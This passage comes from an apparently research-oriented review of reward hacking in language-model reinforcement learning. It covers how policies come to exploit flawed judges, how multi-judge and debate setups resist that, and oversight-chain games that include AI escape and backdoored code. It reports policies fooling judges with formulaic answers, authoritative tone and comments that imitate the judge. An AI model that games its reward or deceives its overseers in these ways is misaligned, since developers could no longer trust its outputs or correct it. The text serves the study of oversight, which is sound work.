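If a pattern takes hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, the waiting time is that number divided by the rate at which the rewards arrive. Doubling the exposure should then halve the wait. Lyu and colleagues found almost exactly this relation. Across the 12 first exploits, their fitted line was

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

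where a slope of −1 would mean that onset scales as one over exposure. The line puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. Patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

The required number of rewards is only roughly fixed, and rewards arrive faster over time because each one makes the pattern more common. The first exploited patterns earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate in the main runs and 2.1 to 3.4 times in the two-pattern runs, where onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. These onsets still fell within the prediction intervals, but the intervals were wide, running from step 44 to step 153 for a predicted onset at step 82.

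The timing also depends on the training setup. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 coding runs in which the policy could pass by exploiting a loophole. Policies that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. For the same starting policy, the time taken to reach that rate changed when the researchers varied the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. With more answers per problem, the policy reached it sooner, probably because it had more chances to find the loophole.

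These results limit what exposure can predict, but they don't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing in the same run under the same recipe. Deng and colleagues also defined onset as a much later point, so their measure includes the time a pattern takes to spread after the policy has begun to exploit it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the discovery of an exploit separately from its spread. In eight settings, they added a bonus to a judge's score for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. The team suspects the feature was too rare in the other two. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because rewards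 for good work also made the feature more common. A format that was hard for the policy to produce spread more slowly after discovery than the other features.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

The 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred all used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy exploited nothing, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. An exposure of 1.92 had been enough for exploitation on hard problems.

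Part of the explanation is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share q of the eight answers accepted, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), with a 7 because of the usual correction for small samples. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

(1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

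The same calculation for a rejected answer, which scores q below the mean, gives −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

| Answers accepted out of eight | q | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 3/4 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

An exploit that is the only accepted answer in its group gets more than four times the advantage of one that shares the group with five other accepted answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when the judge accepts half the answers. Their formula, which leaves out the small-sample correction, gives a lone accepted answer a weight of 0.33 and six accepted answers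 a combined weight of 0.43, or about 0.07 each. Hard problems therefore don't necessarily change the policy more overall, but they concentrate the update on the few answers that the judge accepts, some of which may be exploits.

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Most of this difference would remain in a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, an accepted answer's advantage is 1 − q, where q is the acceptance rate, which gives about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

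A factor of 2.6 can't fully explain why a pattern with an exposure of 9.4 went nowhere. The policy also loses ground each time the judge rejects the pattern, and these penalties are larger on easy problems. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% does much better than average when the judge accepts 22% of all answers, but slightly worse than average, and so tends to lose ground, when the judge accepts 64%. Lyu and colleagues capture this in a refined score:

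expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) ÷ √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by giving lower ranks to patterns that had high exposure on easy problems but never spread.

The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only difference that matters. But the coding runs of Deng and colleagues fit the same explanation. Cheating began earlier when easy problems came first, a common practice, than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, and that correct answers to those problems are too rare to compete with the exploit.

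### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because a pattern's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, and those change as the pattern spreads. At the start, most answers are ordinary attempts that the judge often rejects, so a pattern with a moderate false-positive rate is accepted more often than average. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's own rate and its advantage shrinks towards zero. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread.

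Lyu and colleagues saw a later pattern take hold in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In four of the two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The fourth was the run with the claim of authority and the missing proof. The judge accepted the missing proof more often, but the policy had stopped producing that pattern, so it never took over.

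*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) offers a theory of this competition that compares GRPO to natural selection among kinds of answer. When several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start ends up dominating.

A flaw competes with correct answers as well as with other flaws. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with a planted flaw that made the checker accept wrong answers containing a trigger word. When the checker always accepted these answers, training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, the flaw held training back for a long time but did not cause a complete collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. A serious flaw can therefore do little lasting damage if correct answers earn reward more reliably and the policy can find them.

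To see what happens when a developer patches a flaw, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions, then repeated four of their runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which wasn't the one the policy had exploited first. The policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had originally. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy moved to a different pattern, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

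Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. The pressure moved to a new pattern in only two runs, and exposure predicted the new pattern in one of them. In the other run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers as a whole 26% of the time, so using the pattern gave the policy almost no advantage. The policy instead exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure.

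In a larger experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose strategies in 72 simulated settings with written regulations, such as finance and healthcare. They added a rule against each successful exploit and gave no reward to strategies that broke it. Over many such patches, the policy kept finding loopholes, which became subtler and harder to detect. However, the reward favoured strategies that beat the best score so far, so it encouraged the policy to keep searching more than an ordinary judge's verdict would.

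### From planted patterns to natural ones

Lyu and colleagues used one small policy in their experiments, and the three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Their fitted line suggests why: at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would start after roughly 10,000 steps, if the line holds that far outside the range of the data.

Yet policies sometimes find such exploits without anyone planting them. Huang and colleagues saw this happen after about 450 iterations. In a training run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase with no solution, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them. These policies may have written such answers more often to begin with, or the answers may have become more common during training before the judge's flaw began to matter.

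Rare patterns are also hard to measure. If a pattern is absent from all 4,000 samples, Lyu and colleagues can conclude only that its exposure is probably below about 0.19. That bound is low enough for a run of 300 steps but may not be for a much longer one. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate much smaller probabilities with importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where cheating is common and then corrects for the difference. This is difficult partly because a huge number of different texts can amount to the same cheat.

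The 14 patterns are also much cruder than the fluent wrong solutions that Zhou's judges accepted. Fluent mistakes have no fixed wording, so their propensity and false-positive rate depend on how a researcher groups them.

Naturally occurring flaws may not spread in the same way either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming tasks whose tests sometimes passed wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training, and where wrong programs passed in these samples closely matched where they later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80). But the share of rewarded answers that were wrong didn't grow over 400 steps, likely because the mistakes had little in common. The 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless on the next, whereas a formulaic answer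 can work on every problem, so each reward makes the policy more likely to use it everywhere.

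## With several judges, does the policy exploit the weakest one?

That depends mainly on how the verdicts are combined into one reward. If they are averaged, one lenient judge can be enough to get a bad answer rewarded. If every judge has to accept, the policy gets more reward from bad answers that all the judges accept fairly often, even if no judge is especially weak. Neither rule corrects errors that the judges share, and policies have found such errors in training.

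### One example under four rules

Exposure predicted the first exploit against a single judge. It can be extended to several judges by replacing the judge's false-positive rate with the average combined reward. The example below applies that definition and is not an experimental result.

Suppose exploit A makes up 2% of a policy's answers at the start of training. Judge 1 accepts it 90% and judge 2 accepts it 10% of the time. Exploit B makes up 1% of the answers, and each judge accepts it half the time. Suppose also that the judges err independently, so a mistake by one judge on a particular answer doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

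| Rule | Average reward for A | Average reward for B | Exposure of A | Exposure of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two verdicts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Either judge can veto | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |
| Either judge can approve alone | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.0182 | 0.0075 |
| Judge 2 has the last word | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |

Averaging gives both exploits the same reward per answer, but A earns more in total because the policy writes it twice as often. The optimization pressure goes to judge 1, which supplies nine tenths of A's reward. With a veto, an answer must pass both judges. A does so 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time and B does so 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so B earns more in total even though the policy writes it half as often.

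Letting either judge approve alone is the worst of the four rules here, and it leaves A slightly more exposed than if judge 1 worked alone. When judge 2's verdict is final, judge 1's has no effect and B leads. If judge 1's verdict were final instead, A would lead by 0.018 to 0.005.

The last-word rule also assumes that judge 2 reads the answer itself. If it sees only judge 1's verdict, it can't tell a correct acceptance from a mistaken one. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when each supervisor in a stack acts only on what the previous layer passes on, no later supervisor has finer information than an earlier one.

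A veto also slows exploitation. With 256 answers per training step, as in the runs of Lyu and colleagues, A would earn about 2.6 rewards per step under averaging, while B would earn 0.64 under the veto. The line they fitted to their results predicts the first exploit at about step 107 for A and step 446 for B. The second figure is especially rough because it lies well outside the range of their data.

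Under the veto, A might not spread at all, because a pattern tends to become more common only if it scores higher than the average answer. Suppose the policy solves 17% of its problems, each judge independently accepts 90% of correct answers, and both judges reject all ordinary mistakes. Under the veto, about 14% of ordinary answers would then pass. A passes 9% of the time, so it would become less common, while B would become more common. Under averaging, ordinary answers would score about 0.15 and each exploit would score 0.5, so both exploits would become more common.

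Giving each judge a veto means that more correct answers are rejected. If judges err independently and each accepts 90% of correct answers, two together would accept 81% and five would accept 59%. On a hard problem, where perhaps one attempt in eight is correct, one mistaken rejection can deny reward to the only correct answer.

GRPO gives the only rewarded answer in a group the same advantage whether it fooled one judge or both. On hard problems, averaging the two judges' scores therefore works much like rewarding any answer that either judge approves.

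The same problem arises when each score covers a different quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a reward that added a score for grounding to a score for correctness and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. The sum produced better behaviour than correctness alone. But each part counted whether or not the answer was right, so the model could raise its reward without solving more problems. Multiplying the scores would work more like a veto, because a single zero makes the whole reward zero. The verifier's reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 has this form.

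Researchers had worked out similar rules for reward models, which give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three of them. The first takes the mean score, which, according to the paper, can't stop a policy from exploiting one reward model that overrates an answer. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, which protects against this as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance of the scores. With two yes-or-no judges, a split verdict has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, so a multiple of 2 reduces its reward to zero, and either judge can veto an answer.

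### When judges make the same mistakes

The veto in the example works well because the two acceptance rates multiply, which they do only if the judges err independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the general case. If p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

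share of wrong answers that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This share can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. For exploit A the smaller rate is 10%, so even the strongest possible correlation would raise the share only from 9% to 10%. For exploit B the share could rise from 25% to 50%, which would double B's exposure to 0.005. Under a veto, shared error therefore adds little to exploits that mostly fool one judge, and much more to those that fool both about equally often.

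To measure how often this happens, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge true and false claims from five datasets. On average, two models both accepted a false claim in their written verdicts 13.3% of the time. The team also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. Pairs of probes did so 9.1% of the time. The improvement came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

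People often suggest choosing judges from different model families. In this study, with one kind of probe, doing so lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so mixing families mattered much less than which models were paired. The comparison used probes and a fixed set of claims, though, so it doesn't show how well a mixed pair would resist exploitation by a policy in training.

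More capable judges may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Upgrading both judges should lower their individual error rates, but they may share a larger fraction of the errors that remain.

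### How much do more judges help?

When judges give scores, it helps to split each judge's error into two parts. The common part is the same for every judge, such as a shared liking for confident language. The private part differs from judge to judge. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by k:

variance of the average error = common variance + private variance ÷ k.

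Suppose the common variance is 0.3 and the private variance is 0.7, so that a single judge's error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of judges | Variance of the average error | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

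Using four judges reduces the standard deviation by almost a third, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.55. The last column is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors, is 0.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to real models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

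The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. If the nine judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct labels to combine them.

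Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Kohli's comparison allowed for how much people disagreed about each item, but that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main dataset. When judges picked the better of two answers, the figure was similar, at 2.0 independent judges.

### Searching for errors

An average error is a poor guide to what optimization will find, because optimization selects the answers that the judges overrate most. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters when a policy writes K answers and a panel picks the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance v, the panel will on average overrate its chosen answer by at most

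√(2v log K),

apart from any offset that applies to every answer to the same question. The chosen answer's true quality will fall short of the best available answer's by at most twice that amount.

In the example with variances of 0.3 and 0.7, a single judge choosing among 32 answers could overrate its choice by up to 2.63 on average. Four judges would lower this limit to 1.81, and an unlimited number would lower it to 1.44. The limit rises as the search covers more answers, but adding judges allows a longer search before it reaches 2.63 again, about 1,500 answers with four judges and around 104,000 with an unlimited number. These figures are upper limits, so actual errors may be much smaller.

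Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on real answers. They had a small model write 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems and compared every possible panel from a pool of five judges, using 120 of the problems for the final test. On average, the five-judge panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. No other rule for combining the scores, including taking the lowest score or applying an uncertainty penalty, clearly beat the plain mean.

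This seems to conflict with the worked example, where the rule makes a large difference. But the small model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer in 32 attempts, so the test could have missed a small or moderate difference. The example also describes exploits that the judges treat very differently, and such disagreement may be rare for a small model's ordinary mistakes.

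The guarantee covers a finite search. It extends to searches in which later answers depend on earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors still meet the same assumptions given the search so far. Afrin and Shihab point out that this condition can fail when the policy changes during training. It probably does fail in reward hacking, where the policy moves towards answers that the judges misjudge more and more often.

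Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse training more directly. They study the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, in which an answer's probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ λ).

If the reward is the average of four judges' scores, averaging cuts one judge's error to a quarter of its size but doesn't reduce an error that all four share. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one judge overrates a bad answer by 0.5. The average rises by 0.125, which makes the answer exp(1.25), or about 3.5, times as likely as it would be with correct scores, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If all four judges overrate it by 0.5, the factor is exp(5), or about 148.

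Their theorem assumes that each judge is an independent draw from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As the number of judges grows, the true quality of the ideal policy's answers approaches the quality it would reach by training on the source's average judgement. Adding judges therefore brings the policy towards the best result if that average is correct, and towards a policy fitted to the judges' shared bias if it isn't. The guarantee weakens rapidly as the penalty shrinks, and it doesn't cover runs without a penalty, such as those of Lyu and colleagues. The policies that the team trained with GRPO and two other methods also fell well short of the ideal, so the theorem is at best a rough description of actual training.

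### Can disagreement reveal a shared error?

If judges disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but the amount of disagreement reflects only the private part of their error. With four judges and a private variance of 0.7, the variance of their scores around their mean will average 0.525, whether the common variance is 0.3 or 30.

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal the error that all the judges share. If four judges all give a solution 0.9, it may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.2 with all four making the same mistake. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a gold label, or a further assumption about the errors.

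Using a stronger model in place of a gold label creates the opposite difficulty, because its random errors enter every judge's measured error in the same way and look like an error the judges share. A stronger model may also share errors with the judges, and it will hide those. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reference panel to check the credit that a training judge had newly begun to give. The researchers counted a case as exploitation only if the whole panel rejected the credit, so their figures are lower bounds. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its reward rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. A stronger training judge reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

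Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors without labels by using pairs of claims that can't both be true. They gave each model a claim such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The rate at which two models both accept a claim and its opposite is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim.

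The check misses a false claim when both models accept it and reject the true one, because their verdicts are consistent. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts. If training makes a judge more consistent, the check may catch fewer of its errors, even if the judge is wrong just as often.

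### What happens in training

The main early experiments used reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But after a policy had trained against one reward model, the others agreed less with that model about the policy's answers, especially reward models from a different pretraining run.

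The team then combined reward models in groups of five. Groups whose models came from different pretraining runs worked better than groups from a single run, and both worked better than a single reward model. The results were the same for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of several answers. They fit the arithmetic of common and private error, since models from the same pretraining run start with more errors in common.

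Reward hacking still occurred in every kind of group. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long. A chat assistant overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in a group scored these features highly, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, perhaps because one unreliable reward model can pull down the score of a good answer.

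More recently, *Judging the Judges* trained policies on medical questions, with language model judges scoring each answer against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, policies trained against single judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339. A policy trained against the averaged scores of a Gemini judge and a DeepSeek judge scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the policies trained against each judge alone.

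Ignoring answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed did better. For these answers, about 5% of the total, the researchers replaced the reward with the average of the rest of the group, so the advantage was zero. The policy then scored 0.347, slightly above the best single-judge result. In the worked example, this rule would work much like a veto. Answers A and B would earn reward only when both judges accept them, which happens in 9% of cases for A and 25% for B, but a split verdict would no longer count against an answer. Like a veto, the rule has no effect on a bad answer that both judges like.

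The study measured quality with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gain could come from features that this model also overrates. A second version, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, scored 0.364. The concern is greater for that version because GPT-4o-mini was one of the two training judges.

Rentschler and Roberts used mathematics problems, so they could check the answers against a key. Their policy had collapsed after long training with itself as the only judge. To see whether more judges would prevent this, they added frozen judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, making four in all. The reward rose more smoothly than before, and accuracy on GSM8K again improved at first. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had rediscovered answer templates that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions in them were wrong.

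Simple averaging doesn't explain this result, because the reward averaged the logarithm of each judge's probability of "Yes", which works much like multiplying the probabilities. Suppose three judges give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.29. An answer to which all four judges give 0.6 gets 0.6 by either method. The reward therefore favoured answers that every judge scored highly over answers that only the weakest judge scored highly, and the policy found some that most of the judges scored highly. The experiment had only one combination of judges and one policy, so it can't show how common this outcome is.

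When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge and gave it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness.

The logarithm may also explain why so few examples were enough. Late in training, the judge might give one wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.99, a difference of 0.04 in reward. On a problem where the judge has the correct answer, it might give a right solution 0.95 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6. Rentschler and Roberts didn't divide by the standard deviation in their update, so one such problem could carry as much weight as about 110 of the others. They didn't test this explanation.

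These results resemble an older one from image recognition. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found that combining weak defences didn't produce a strong one against an attacker who adapted to the combination.

### Chains of overseers

Nested scalable oversight uses a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step must succeed for the chain to succeed, whereas the judges in a panel all assess the same answer, so a veto can work even if only one of them spots the flaw.

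Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model each step as a game between an overseer and an adversary. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)),

so an adversary that leads by 400 points has odds of ten to one in its favour. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

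Adding steps has two opposing effects. Each step covers a smaller difference in ability, which makes it easier, but there are more steps that can fail. In one case that the researchers illustrate, the final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability. At equal general ability, an overseer leads an adversary by 200 points in the game, and each player's rating in the game rises point for point with general ability. Their formula then gives these results:

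| Steps | Adversary's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best, but they raise the chance of success by only about three percentage points. Extra steps help much more when the overseer has a larger advantage at equal ability. If the adversary has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

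The researchers estimated ratings for language models in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a malicious function in a program that the overseer inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers before a judge. The estimated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, given the best number of steps and a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

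The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while an overseer that plays at random almost never wins the other games. The debates also covered only a few sets of questions. More capable judges did better on most of these sets, but on one, performance stayed mostly flat as judge capability increased.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chain's chance of success is higher than the product. Two steps that each succeed 43% of the time, and always succeed or fail together, give a 43% chance of overall success instead of 18%. With a veto, by contrast, judges that fail together do worse than independent ones. Dependence can also hurt a chain, because a model might pass one step with an undetected flaw and then be a worse overseer than its rating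 implies. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors either larger or smaller.

The model also leaves out training against the overseer. The researchers instructed existing models to play the adversary and treated each model's rating as fixed. A policy trained against one overseer can get better at beating it without becoming more capable in general, which would lower the success rate at that step. In Debate, the more capable models were no better at misleading the judge when they were instructed to argue a side, but they might become better at it if they were rewarded for winning.

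## Does adding an opposing critic protect the judge?

An opposing critic can protect the judge, but the critic needs limits. In the main experiment on this question, a policy that trained against a judge alone soon learned to fool it and then became less accurate. With an opposing critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there. This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write, because without that limit the critic fooled the judge instead.

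### How debate training works

In the version Kenton and colleagues tested, one model plays both policy and critic. The policy writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and in some runs the policy replies with a rebuttal. Each player reasons before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning. The judge then rules eight times on whether the final answer in the policy's original solution is right. The policy's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

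Suppose the policy's solution to the picture problem ends in 31 instead of the correct 41. Without a critic, the judge might accept it in six of eight verdicts, for a reward of 0.75. If the critic points out the faulty sum and the judge rejects the solution in all eight verdicts, the policy gets 0 and the critic gets 1. A solution ending in 41 should keep most of its favorable verdicts, provided the judge rejects bad objections. The wrong answer then loses its advantage over the right one, and training no longer reinforces it.

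Each round trains only one turn, picked at random. The algorithm keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues each one to a verdict. It then compares either several solutions to the same problem, each with its own critique, or several critiques of the same solution. With two turns, each role gets about half of the training.

After training, developers keep only the policy's first answer. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that the critique and rebuttal exist to make the reward more accurate, and the user only needs a good solution. The critic therefore doesn't have to be honest. They compare it to an attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. Debate training succeeds if the policy's first answers are correct, even if the critic lies or the debates are poor.

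### The main experiment

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

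The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts say nothing about which answers are right. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

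MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If the policy's errors become more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 87% to 75%, but the MCC falls to 0.33. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can reveal hacking by either side.

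With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily. Reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The team also trained a policy directly on the answer key to see how much better it could get.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
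|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 | 0.717 |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That percentage is uncertain because only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together.

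The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that works only if training stops at the right moment is of little use. But the critic slows training. The learning rate was a quarter of the single-judge rate, to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems.

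It isn't clear why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with the answer key. To test whether the policy and critic were still improving, the team pitted policies against critics from slightly different points in training. The policy stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic after about 25%. The plateau therefore doesn't seem to come from both sides continuing to improve and offsetting each other's gains.

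Two simpler changes to the single-judge setup also failed to protect the judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than the original. In the other, the policy had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the original setup and then fell faster.

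The experiment also produced evidence about why judges are so easy to exploit. When the policy trained on the answer key, its reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when it trained with a judge, and cutting the training data to a fifth made this contrast between the two methods stronger. The team concludes that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, probably because the judge makes similar mistakes on many problems. This fits Zhang's programming runs, where wrong programs that worked on only one task didn't spread.

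### What the policy learned to write

When trained against the judge alone, the policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, which the prompts call Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed.

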